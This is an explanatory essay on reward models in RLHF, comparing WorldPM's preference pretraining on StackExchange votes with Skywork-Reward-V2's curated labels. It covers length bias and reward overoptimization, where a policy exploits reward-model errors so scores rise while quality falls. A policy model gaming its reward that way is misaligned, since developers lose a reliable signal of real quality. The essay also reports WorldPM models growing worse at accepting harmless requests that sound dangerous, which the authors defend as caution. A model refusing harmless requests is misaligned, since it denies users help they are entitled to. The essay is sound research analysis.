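# Reward models built on preference-trained checkpoints: better generalization or inherited bias

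## What a reward model learns from, and where its starting weights come from

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score that should predict how much people will like the answer. Companies that build chat assistants need this score because nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. They collect examples of people choosing between two answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

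Nearly every reward model starts as a copy of another model, usually an ordinary language model from an open family such as Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google) or Qwen (Alibaba). Some developers now start from weights already trained on millions of choices between answers, and the resulting reward models score higher on benchmarks. The dispute is over what else these models inherit, which could be a general ability to tell good answers from bad ones, but could also be a bias toward long answers, flattery or the style of one company's models. Every reward model built on the same weights would then share that bias.

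### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The marks can come from paid annotators, votes on a public forum, automatic checks such as unit tests, or another language model. Human marks are noisy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the accuracy ceiling for earlier human-labelled test sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators often disagree.

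A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. To turn the model into a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, the scalar head, and keep the rest. In the standard design, which *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes, the network reads the prompt and answer as one sequence, and a linear layer maps the internal vector at the final token to a single number. The head is new, but the billions of weights that compute this vector come from the original model. Reward model training usually adjusts those weights too, starting from the values that earlier training gave them.

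The link between pairs and scores comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write $r_c$ for the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ for the score of the rejected one. The model treats the difference as the log-odds that people prefer the chosen answer:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log P$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so $P$ is about 0.82 and the loss about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, $P$ drops to about 0.18 and the loss rises to about 1.70. Training adjusts the difference between the scores in proportion to $1 - P$, so the swapped pair has more than four times the effect of the correctly ordered one. The formula uses only this difference, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2.0 is meaningful only relative to another answer's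 score.

The loss also contains no term for *why* people preferred an answer. If the chosen answers in a dataset are longer more often than not, a score that rises with length will lower the loss, and training will find it. A bias of this sort is just one more term in the sum. Take a short answer that is better than its rival by 1.0. Suppose the model also adds 0.003 points per token, and the rival is 500 tokens longer. Length gives the rival 1.5 points, quality takes back 1.0, and the worse answer wins by 0.5. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that into a 62% chance that people prefer it. (Break-even is at 333 extra tokens.)

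*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports how a Llama-based reward model scored three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which mentions quantum superposition, got 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with the wrong word, "entanglement", lowered the score by only 0.01. The wrong sentence with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics got 4.66. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher score to length. A single example can't separate the effect of the clause's length from that of its content, but either way, adding the clause raised the score far more than using the correct word did.

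### How the score steers a language model

Best-of-N is the simpler use of a reward model. The developer samples N answers to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change.

In reinforcement learning it changes. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the quantity to maximize is

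$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the model it started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' distributions over answers are, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) writes it in an equivalent form, in which the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to $\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. Errors in the score are therefore divided by $\lambda$ and exponentiated. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the half-point mistake in the length example multiplies the odds of the worse answer against the better one by $e^2$, about 7.4.

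Both methods favour high-scoring answers, whether the score reflects quality or an error in the answer's favour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the mildest version of this problem, in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by quality's share of the score's variance. The same formula can be applied to the length bias by treating length as the noise. If quality has a standard deviation of 1.0 across candidate answers and length has one of 300 tokens, a bias of 0.003 points per token contributes a standard deviation of 0.9 to the score. Quality's share of the variance is then 1/(1 + 0.81), or 55%, so on average 55% of the gain in score comes from better quality and 45% from extra length.

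Noise like that only reduces the gain from optimization, but Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that optimizing too far can reverse it. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment, had it label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized against the smaller models. Under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the 6-billion-parameter model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For best-of-N, its score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and further sampling lowers it. Independent, well-behaved noise cannot produce a fall, so either the errors have a less well-behaved distribution than the formula assumes, or some of them depend on features of the answer that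 optimization can push to extremes.

With ordinary reward models, answer quality can start to fall after only a little optimization. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had reward models pick among up to 32 samples per prompt. On a set of coding problems, many of the models picked worse answers as the number of samples grew.

More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted their results with an R² of 97 to 99%. By that formula, going from 100,000 comparisons to 15 million would increase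 the achievable gain by only about a fifth, assuming every comparison is relevant to every prompt. Their labels differed from that model's scores by random noise at most, so the result is not evidence that more data would correct a bias repeated in every new comparison.

### From backbone to checkpoint to fine-tuning

The basic way to make a reward model is to fit a language model, called the backbone, to a preference dataset. In preference pretraining, a developer first trains the backbone on a very large set of preference pairs and saves the result as a preference checkpoint. That developer, or anyone who downloads the weights, then fine-tunes the checkpoint on a smaller set chosen for the job. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, credit the idea to Askell and colleagues, who in 2021 trained on forum votes before fine-tuning on about 5,000 human-labelled samples. In WorldPM, the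 backbone is Qwen2.5, the checkpoint is trained on 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the final datasets have about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. The checkpoint's training set is about 2,000 times the size of the smallest final dataset.

Fine-tuning can correct a bias only if its own preference pairs count against that bias. For example, the checkpoint might have learned the 0.003 points per token described earlier from forum votes. If the two answers in every fine-tuning pair are equally long, the length term cancels out of $r_c - r_r$. The loss then doesn't directly change that term, however many pairs there are, and the bias remains. In a real network, the bias might still shift, because features share weights and training on one thing changes others. But a low loss on the final dataset is weak evidence that an older bias has gone.

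A bias can get into the finished reward model by three routes, and each needs its own experiment.

A reward model can inherit preferences from its backbone, the language model it is built on. To isolate this effect, researchers train reward models on different backbones with identical preference pairs and settings, as Christian and colleagues did with Llama and Gemma. The backbone also affects performance. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that RLHF results can degrade badly when the reward model and the language model being trained come from different lineages.

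A reward model built on a preference-trained checkpoint starts from weights that have already been through large-scale preference training. The right comparison for isolating the effect of that training is to fine-tune the checkpoint and its raw backbone on the same final dataset. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison to see whether accuracy improves. Testing for inherited bias requires running it again and measuring the bias directly.

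A reward model can inherit bias through its labels, from the models that decided which answer in a pair was better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which language models label part of the data, guided by human examples, and reward models help decide which of the remaining pairs to keep. Testing for bias from the labels means keeping the prompts and answers the same and changing who labels them.

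The three routes are hard to separate in practice, which means a result about one is at most a hint about the other two. A preference checkpoint reflects both its backbone and the labels it was trained on, so a bias toward longer answers in a reward model built on WorldPM could come from Qwen2.5, StackExchange voters or the fine-tuning set. Many reward models also start from an instruction-tuned language model, so the backbone itself has typically had some preference training.

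### What the benchmarks compare

Nearly all the evidence comparing reward models comes from a few public tests, most of which measure how often the right answer gets the higher score.

- RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, compares one chosen with one rejected answer in chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.
- RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, mostly sets one right answer against three wrong ones, largely on human-written prompts that had not appeared in earlier tests, so guessing gets 25%.
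- RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, compares a correct answer with a subtly wrong one, usually from the same model, and varies the length and formatting of both.
- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), by Frick and colleagues, compares scores with 16,038 human votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and separately with checkable right and wrong answers.
- RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios, for which Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, built both pairs and best-of-N lists out of ratings by GPT-4.
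- JudgeBench, which Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built for LLM judges (language models prompted to pick the better answer), has 350 pairs of one correct and one subtly wrong GPT-4o answer to hard questions.

These remain the standard tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that JudgeBench has since added 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2024 GPT-4o did barely better than chance on JudgeBench, but *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives the language model Kimi-K3 a starting score of 93.5% there and 94.4% on RewardBench 2. The tests also differ in whose judgment counts as right. A high score on RMB partly reflects agreement with GPT-4, which matched human annotators on about three quarters of the pairs that Zhou and colleagues checked.

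Researchers take three main positions on building reward models from preference-trained checkpoints. Wang and colleagues argue that large-scale preference training transfers to new tasks and makes models rely less on shortcuts such as length. Liu and colleagues at Skywork credit the success of their reward models to careful curation of the preference pairs as well as the number of pairs. Christian and colleagues argue that a reward model inherits values from its starting weights and that fine-tuning often fails to erase them.

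## The case that preference pretraining transfers

Collecting comparisons from paid annotators is slow and costs money, but users of question-and-answer websites have voted on answers for free for years. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) used such votes for preference pretraining, and 5.8 million of its pairs came from StackExchange. The aim was better sample efficiency, meaning more accuracy from the same small number of human labels. Models with this pretraining were more accurate after fine-tuning on either 500 or 5,000 pairs.

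Two of their other results complicate the case for transfer. When Askell and colleagues pretrained on the preference loss alone, the model did worse after fine-tuning than one that had skipped the stage, so they also kept training it to predict text. Ranked pairs, which teach that one answer beats another, also transferred less well than a binary task in which the model learns to call a single answer good or bad. They guessed that fine-tuning has to undo part of the old ranking before the model can learn a new one. If so, preference checkpoints were already passing on rankings that hindered fine-tuning in 2021.

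Wang and colleagues, who built WorldPM, write that they follow the binary approach. But their loss is the ranked kind, which compares two different answers to the same question, and they describe no text-prediction loss alongside it. It evidently works anyway, perhaps because they used 15 million pairs or newer backbones, but they didn't test the alternatives.

### Turning upvotes into 15 million pairs

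Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, published WorldPM in May 2025. They studied whether preference training improves predictably with more data and larger models, as language modelling does.

Each StackExchange question serves as a prompt. Each answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the person who asked the question accepted it. Two randomly picked answers with different scores make a pair, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer. Most questions have only one answer and many answers have no votes, so much of the site yields no pairs. The rest gave about 15 million pairs, or about 30 billion tokens.

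One of these pairs comes from the physics site, where someone asked whether a non-rotating planet could have gravity. The chosen answer (4 votes) explains in a paragraph that everything with mass has gravity. The rejected one (0 votes) digresses into tidal locking, Pluto's moon and a book by Isaac Asimov. Other pairs are much closer, such as two sensible answers to a beginner about freelance web development, which got 11 and 8 votes.

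Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs whose scores differed by 1–2, 3–5, 6–10, and 11 or more votes, and concluded that the size of the gap makes no real difference. That's about right on average, but results differ on individual benchmarks. On RewardBench, the model trained on the narrowest gaps scored 79.9% and the one trained on the widest scored 85.2%. On RM-Bench the order reverses, with 75.2% for the narrowest and 71.1% for the widest.

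Before settling on StackExchange, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. They also tried StackExchange's mathematics site alone, and included ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, for reference. The scores are percentages of pairs in which the right answer came out ahead:

| Training data | PPE, human votes | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
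| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics site only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

StackExchange scores higher than the other two forums in every column. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its stricter moderation, and they found that filtering the Quora pairs with an existing reward model closed most of the gap.

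Reddit may have lost partly because of how Wang and colleagues built the pairs. An early comment has longer to collect votes, so a higher score can mean only that someone posted first. To avoid this, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, also made from Reddit votes, counts a comment as preferred only if it appeared later than its rival and still scored higher, as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains. Wang and colleagues describe no such rule. Reddit votes can carry a usable signal after cleaning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, selected by vote margin, engagement, posting time and length. The judge agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time, but it was tested on the same kind of story it had trained on, so the number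 isn't comparable with the table above. Still, it means that Reddit's poor result there reflects the use of raw votes more than Reddit users' judgment.

### What improved with scale

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on one pass through the StackExchange pairs. During training, they measured the Bradley–Terry loss on twelve test sets from outside the forum. Lower is better, and a model that gives every answer the same score gets 0.69. They were looking for a power law, in which each doubling of the training data cuts the loss by the same percentage.

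On the adversarial tests, where the rejected answer looks good but contains a planted error, leaves something out or misses the question, Wang and colleagues found that loss fell steadily at all three model sizes as the preference data grew. This is the paper's clearest scaling result, and it bears on the worry about inherited bias, because a model that had learned only superficial tastes from forum voters should not keep getting better at rejecting polished wrong answers. They suggest that reward models may score such answers too highly because they have been trained on too little preference data.

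On objective tests, which have checkable right answers, the results depended heavily on model size. The 1.5B model improved on none of the six. The 7B model improved a little on a set of short coding problems and on following checkable instructions, but got worse on a harder coding set and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the 72B model improved on all six. Wang and colleagues call this emergence, but three model sizes, with a tenfold jump between the largest two, are too few to tell a sudden change from a gradual one. A plausible reading is that training on votes helps a model use its existing knowledge when it scores an answer, but adds little knowledge of subjects like chemistry or programming. The 72B backbone has more knowledge to use, so the gain would depend on the backbone as much as on the votes.

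The subjective tests showed no such trend. These measure agreement with Chatbot Arena voters, with the trained annotators behind the HelpSteer2 dataset, and with GPT-4's ratings in RMB. The loss levelled off early or rose, and the 72B model did about as well as the 7B.

Some of that could be an artefact of the loss. Suppose people agree with a model's choices 70% of the time. If its two scores always differ by 0.85, the average loss is about 0.61. If further training stretches the difference to 2.0 without changing any choices, the loss rises to 0.73, because the model is now too confident about pairs on which people disagree. But this can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also compared the models after refitting the scale of the scores, which removes the overconfidence, and adjusting for length and formatting. The 72B model then mostly beat the 7B, but more training data still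 didn't help, and they leave the reason as an open question.

The WorldPM paper also suggests that the labels themselves may be unreliable. In one Chatbot Arena example, a user asks for a proof or disproof of the claim that if *a* divides *b* and *c* divides *d*, then *a* + *c* divides *b* + *d*. The claim is false (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13), yet the human voter preferred a bogus proof that it is true. WorldPM scored the bogus proof −1.84 and the correct counterexample 0.76, which the benchmark counts as a mistake by WorldPM. Hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens.

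Wang and colleagues report mixed safety results in an appendix. On RMB's harmlessness test, the loss fell for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B and rose for the 72B. Late in training, the models got worse on harmless requests that sound dangerous, while still recognizing the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues read this as growing caution and defend it by arguing that an answer about weapons in a game might help someone with real ones. It's not obvious why votes on programming and mathematics answers would make a model more cautious, and they don't trace the effect to particular preference pairs.

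After about 12.6 million samples, roughly four-fifths of the way through training, the 72B model's training loss dropped suddenly and its gradients spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. That's possible, but it is one event in one run, and a change in the mix of incoming pairs could also make the loss drop. Their fine-tuning experiments give the idea little support. They fine-tuned checkpoints saved after 5, 10 and 15 million samples, and the 5-million-sample checkpoint already showed a substantial gain. Accuracy on objective tests rose fairly consistently after that, while the other measures fluctuated a lot.

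### Fine-tuning with and without the checkpoint

The scaling curves describe WorldPM before fine-tuning. For someone who wants to build a reward model on it, the comparison with plain Qwen2.5 after the same fine-tuning matters more. Wang and colleagues ran it on HelpSteer2, on UltraFeedback (which has labels from GPT-4) and on a collection from the RLHFlow project. (Their link for the last one leads to a dataset with "80K" in its name, but they give the size as 800,000 throughout.)

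The paper's headline percentages are relative, so they look larger than the gains in points. For example, a rise from 60.75 to 69.30 on RM-Bench's code questions is 8.55 points but appears as 14%. The table gives absolute scores after style control for a selection of tests at 72B, first without WorldPM and then with it. The last row averages all 18 reward model tests in the paper, including those not shown.

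| Test (72B models) | HelpSteer2 (7K) | UltraFeedback (100K) | RLHFlow (800K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 64.76 → 66.68 | 65.12 → 66.94 | 68.14 → 68.93 |
| RMB, helpfulness | 77.76 → 78.53 | 79.80 → 81.73 | 79.26 → 80.89 |
| PPE, coding | 70.50 → 78.76 | 75.02 → 79.46 | 82.28 → 82.39 |
| PPE, mathematics | 69.94 → 77.17 | 72.77 → 78.16 | 79.36 → 83.01 |
| RM-Bench, code | 60.75 → 69.30 | 67.32 → 70.18 | 72.15 → 73.46 |
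| RM-Bench, mathematics | 72.78 → 77.69 | 73.72 → 77.79 | 87.81 → 86.20 |
| RewardBench, harder chat | 84.87 → 87.28 | 84.54 → 83.00 | 84.21 → 84.54 |
| OffsetBias (adversarial) | 83.14 → 89.76 | 87.29 → 88.05 | 87.89 → 87.47 |
| RMB, harmlessness | 69.42 → 70.34 | 69.57 → 68.43 | 60.47 → 59.96 |
| RewardBench, safety | 92.03 → 93.51 | 93.45 → 93.51 | 92.09 → 92.03 |
| Average of all 18 | 78.0 → 81.3 | 79.6 → 81.0 | 82.0 → 82.3 |

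With 7,000 pairs, the checkpoint adds 3.3 points on average and lowers only one of 18 scores, with large gains on coding and mathematics. Models built from WorldPM and 7,000 pairs average 81.3, close to the 82.0 that plain Qwen2.5 reaches with 800,000. At 7B the scores are even closer, at 78.5 and 78.6. This is the paper's strongest evidence for transfer, and it shows the sample efficiency that Askell and colleagues sought, now measured on tests unrelated to the fine-tuning set.

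With RLHFlow's 800,000 pairs, most of the advantage disappears at 72B. The average gain is 0.3 points, and seven of the 18 scores fall, including three of the four safety scores and RM-Bench mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the size and quality of the RLHFlow data. The 7B model doesn't quite follow the same pattern. Its average gain is 2.6 points with HelpSteer2, 1.2 with UltraFeedback and 1.3 with RLHFlow. The three datasets also differ in who labelled them and what they cover, so size alone may not explain the trend.

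Many of the small changes are probably noise. The paper reports one score per cell, with no repeat runs or error bars. Every score on RM-Bench's chat questions is a multiple of 1/258, which fits a set of 258 pairs. The drop from 85.66 to 84.50 with RLHFlow would then amount to three pairs.

Part of the gain on HelpSteer2 may also come from earlier training on the task format. A plain language model starts fine-tuning with a new scalar head and no training in scoring answers. With 7,000 pairs in batches of 128, it gets about 55 weight updates per pass through the data, and might need many of them just to learn the format. The WorldPM checkpoint has already had 1,536 updates of training on scoring answers. Pretraining a second checkpoint on the same StackExchange answers with the votes shuffled, then fine-tuning both, would help show how much the votes themselves contribute, but Wang and colleagues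 report no such control. They also did not try a backbone from another family, so whether Llama or Gemma would benefit as much is unknown.

The WorldPM paper also used the fine-tuned models for best-of-N sampling, where the reward model picks the best of 64 answers from a Qwen2.5 chat model. LLM judges then graded the picks on the public benchmarks Arena Hard and AlpacaEval. For the 7B reward model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, starting from WorldPM raised the Arena Hard score from 65.88 to 70.27. With RLHFlow, it raised Arena Hard from 72.41 to 74.62 but lowered AlpacaEval from 53.24 to 50.97.

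### Training a language model with WorldPM

Accuracy on preference pairs is a proxy for what developers care about, which is how good a language model becomes when the reward model trains it. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) concluded from repeated experiments that reward model benchmarks "do not accurately predict" how well the trained language models perform. Raychev and colleagues later found a similar problem with judges that write out their verdicts. For creative writing, judges that reasoned before choosing agreed more often with the reference labels, but judges that answered immediately trained the better language model in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to a larger judge.

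The reinforcement learning result is therefore stronger evidence than another point on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues trained two 72B reward models on the same in-house preference data, but started only one of them from WorldPM. They then used each reward model to train QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, with GRPO. This algorithm samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average.

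| Evaluation of the trained model | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM |
|---|---|---|
| In-house: code | 56.63 | 64.51 |
| In-house: instruction following | 61.19 | 66.22 |
| In-house: creative writing | 73.52 | 78.07 |
| In-house: mathematics | 60.06 | 62.37 |
| In-house: open questions | 70.32 | 71.42 |
| Arena Hard | 91.06 | 93.13 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.90 | 91.04 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.56 | 8.62 |

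All eight scores went up. Both runs used the same reward model size, fine-tuning data, language model and algorithm, so the starting weights are the most likely cause. The paper's abstract reports in-house gains of 4 to 8%, which is accurate for code, instruction following and writing, but mathematics rose by only 2.3 points and open questions by 1.1.

The code score of 64.51 is presumably a rating, not the share of programs that run correctly, because Wang and colleagues modelled the in-house tests on Arena Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers. If the judge and the reward model favor the same features, the score can rise without the code getting better. Wang and colleagues don't publish the in-house data or prompts, so nobody outside Alibaba can rerun the experiment.

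I'd most like to see the writing result replicated with another group's judges, because writing is an area where reward models are still needed.

Wang and colleagues note that developers can now check most mathematics and code with fixed rules, and factual claims with search. They conclude that this leaves reward models mainly for subjective matters such as style and helpfulness, where more votes did not lower the test loss. They expect progress there to come more from better annotation than from larger-scale pretraining.

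### Whose preferences the votes record

Wang and colleagues prefer forum votes to commissioned labels partly because they want to reduce the influence of "a small number of humans" on what a reward model learns, and a forum has far more voters than an annotation project has staff. In the model card for Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, the team also argues that a large enough model can find the reasons behind people's votes, even though the votes may look random. They compare this to predicting the next word, which also looks like a crude task but which a model can do well only by learning how language works. Likewise, they argue, a model that predicts 90% of votes correctly must have learned what people value in general.

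People may vote for reasons unrelated to quality. They may upvote an answer because it came first or because a well-known user wrote it. The loss doesn't depend on why people voted, so any such reason that leaves traces in the text can affect the score.

The voters are also less varied than the name "World Preference Modeling" suggests. Most of the content comes from Stack Overflow, a programming site, and the mathematics site, with the rest spread across more than 170 other StackExchange sites. Most answers have fewer than ten upvotes, so a typical pair records the opinion of a few people interested in the topic, and the variety comes from having millions of pairs.

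Variety in the training data may not matter much, judging by the 800,000-pair comparison. The model trained only on the mathematics site predicted Chatbot Arena votes as well (62.9%) as the one trained on all of StackExchange (62.8%). Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. It is good evidence for that, but it undercuts the idea that StackExchange votes work because they come from many communities. Those votes also don't clearly beat a few careful annotators at this task. Plain Qwen2.5-7B trained on HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs reached 62.1% on the Arena votes without style control and 63.3% with it.

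A better argument for votes is that they capture things annotation guidelines leave out. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of people's judgment written criteria can capture, using 42 tasks that include votes on Stack Overflow and mathematics answers. They searched for criteria that predict the judgments, had programs and language models score each text on them, and compared the result with a model trained directly on the texts. The direct model predicted the judgments better in every field. The criteria missed 8 to 28% of the predictable preference in software tasks and 8 to 26% in mathematics, and did worst on community votes. So a model trained on votes can learn real preferences that nobody has managed to write down. But Spangher and colleagues first screened their data for misleading signals, such as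 the time of day of a post. Wang and colleagues describe no comparable screening, and decided against filtering their votes with other reward models because the result would reflect what those models favor.

### What others have done with it

Few people have downloaded the base checkpoint and three fine-tuned versions that Qwen released publicly. In March 2026, their Hugging Face page showed 75 downloads for the base checkpoint and 762 for the UltraFeedback version. By June, the monthly count on Qwen's page for the base checkpoint was 18. In August, the site listed five models that cite the paper by Wang and colleagues, four of them Qwen's own. The checkpoint has 72 billion parameters and is expensive to fine-tune, which may be enough to explain the low use. Companies could also be using it without saying so.

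Other researchers have used WorldPM as a baseline. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), for instance, compares against the UltraFeedback version. But no independent team appears to have replicated the experiment comparing results with and without preference pretraining, or published its own reward model built on WorldPM.

Work with forum votes continues on a smaller scale. *LLUMI* (2026) describes a writing assistant for mental health support, trained partly on 4,390 pairs based on votes in Reddit communities. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses 41,238 training pairs from StackExchange to study whether preference training makes language models write more like people. Neither project pretrains a general reward model. The scaling study by Aouad and colleagues is closer to that goal, but its labels don't come from voters, and its largest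 trained reward model has 4 billion parameters. In WorldPM, even the 7B model was too small to improve on most of the objective tests.

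## The case that curation matters more than scale

Wang and colleagues trained on 15 million pairs drawn from one website's votes, with little curation. In July 2025, two months after WorldPM, Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI released Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of eight reward models that takes nearly the opposite approach. They argue that most public preference data is too noisy to help, however much is collected, and that a small number of careful human labels can show which pairs are worth keeping. Their largest models have 8 billion parameters, and the two of that size built on Llama beat every earlier open reward model in the comparison, including models with 70 billion parameters, on all seven benchmarks.

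Simply combining public datasets doesn't seem to improve reward models. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of about 40 popular preference datasets, and another on all of them together. The model trained on all of them averaged 68.9% across the seven benchmarks, half a point below the best model trained on a single dataset. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes scored highest on PPE's human votes (69.4%) but averaged only 61.7% across the benchmarks.

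These datasets probably contradict each other, since combining them should have helped if their errors were independent noise. Liu and colleagues mention, without giving numbers, that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments, the models tended to rely on text formatting instead. Contradictions between datasets might also explain why raw StackExchange votes worked for WorldPM, since voters on one site share something like a common standard, but neither group tested this.

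### What SynPref-40M contains

The Skywork dataset, SynPref-40M, has 40 million public pairs from over 40 sources on Hugging Face. In more than 99% of them, a language model wrote the prompt, the answers or both. Over 95% are in English. Requests for information and coding questions make up 73% of the prompts, and creative writing makes up 4%. Liu and colleagues used language models to estimate how contentious the pairs are, and the models classified about three quarters as objective. So the pipeline mostly has to judge whether an answer is correct, which is easier to check than whether it is well written.

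### Labelling the first million pairs

The work starts from 80,000 pairs that Skywork published with its first generation of reward models. Stage 1 adds just under a million more over eight rounds.

Before anyone labels a pair of answers, language models write notes giving the type of task, how objective and how controversial the question is, what a user would want from an answer, and a guideline for judging the pair. Human annotators check and edit the notes, then pick the better answer. They must use a search engine to check factual claims, and for code they have a language model run the program. They may consult chatbots but must make the decision themselves. If they can't tell which answer is better, they discard the pair. Their choices are the "gold" labels.

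Each round then has three steps.

1. Liu and colleagues train a reward model on "silver" labels, which come from language models, and test it on the gold pairs.
2. They look for unlabelled pairs that resemble the gold pairs the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. If $P$ is the probability the model gives to the human choice, they retrieve up to eight similar pairs when $P \le 0.5$ and $\lceil 8(1-P) \rceil$ otherwise. A gold pair with $P = 0.6$ brings in four new pairs, and one with $P = 0.95$ brings in one.
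3. A group of language models labels the new pairs. Each judge sees up to eight similar gold pairs as examples and votes several times, with the two answers in random order. The pooled votes become new silver labels.

Fewer than 20 annotators, some of whom co-wrote the paper, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than half a percent of the final training set, though the paper gives only an upper limit of 500,000 labels. Each label cost between 10 and 70 cents.

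### Filtering the rest without people

Stage 2 handles the remaining 39 million or so pairs automatically, with two filters.

The first filter uses the best reward model from stage 1. If this model agrees with a pair's existing label, even barely, the pair keeps its label. If it disagrees, the language model judges label the pair, again using gold examples. For the second filter, Liu and colleagues train a separate reward model on human-verified pairs alone. They keep a pair only if its label matches the preference of this gold model and of either the stage 1 model or the judges. After both stages, 26 million pairs remained.

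Reward models used as filters may keep the pairs that match their own biases. If both filtering models add points for length, like the one in the earlier example, they could both reject a pair in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one. The remaining pairs would then favour long answers more than the original data did.

Liu and colleagues checked the filters by having people judge random samples. People agreed with the label on 86% of the kept pairs, and with the reversal on 92% of the pairs the filters marked for reversal. When two first-generation Skywork models did the filtering instead, the figures were 71% and 60%. Liu and colleagues conclude that their filters reduce systematic errors.

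The filters are clearly much better than the old models, but an agreement rate can't show whether the remaining errors are systematic. The 14% of kept pairs that people disputed could be scattered at random or mostly cases where the longer answer won. Liu and colleagues don't break down the disputed pairs or report a sample size.

### What the ablations show

An ablation repeats an experiment with one part taken out, to see how much that part contributed. Liu and colleagues ran most of theirs on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. This table shows average benchmark scores as stage 1 went on:

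| Training pairs | Seed | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human labels | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered without human labels, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human labels | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human labels, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

In stage 2, a model trained with another 12 million uncurated pairs did not beat the seed model. Curated pairs kept raising the score, with the largest gains in stage 2.

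Liu and colleagues report that human guidance adds 8 to 9 points in the versions with reversed pairs. Without those pairs, it adds 4.8 points, which is still a large gain.

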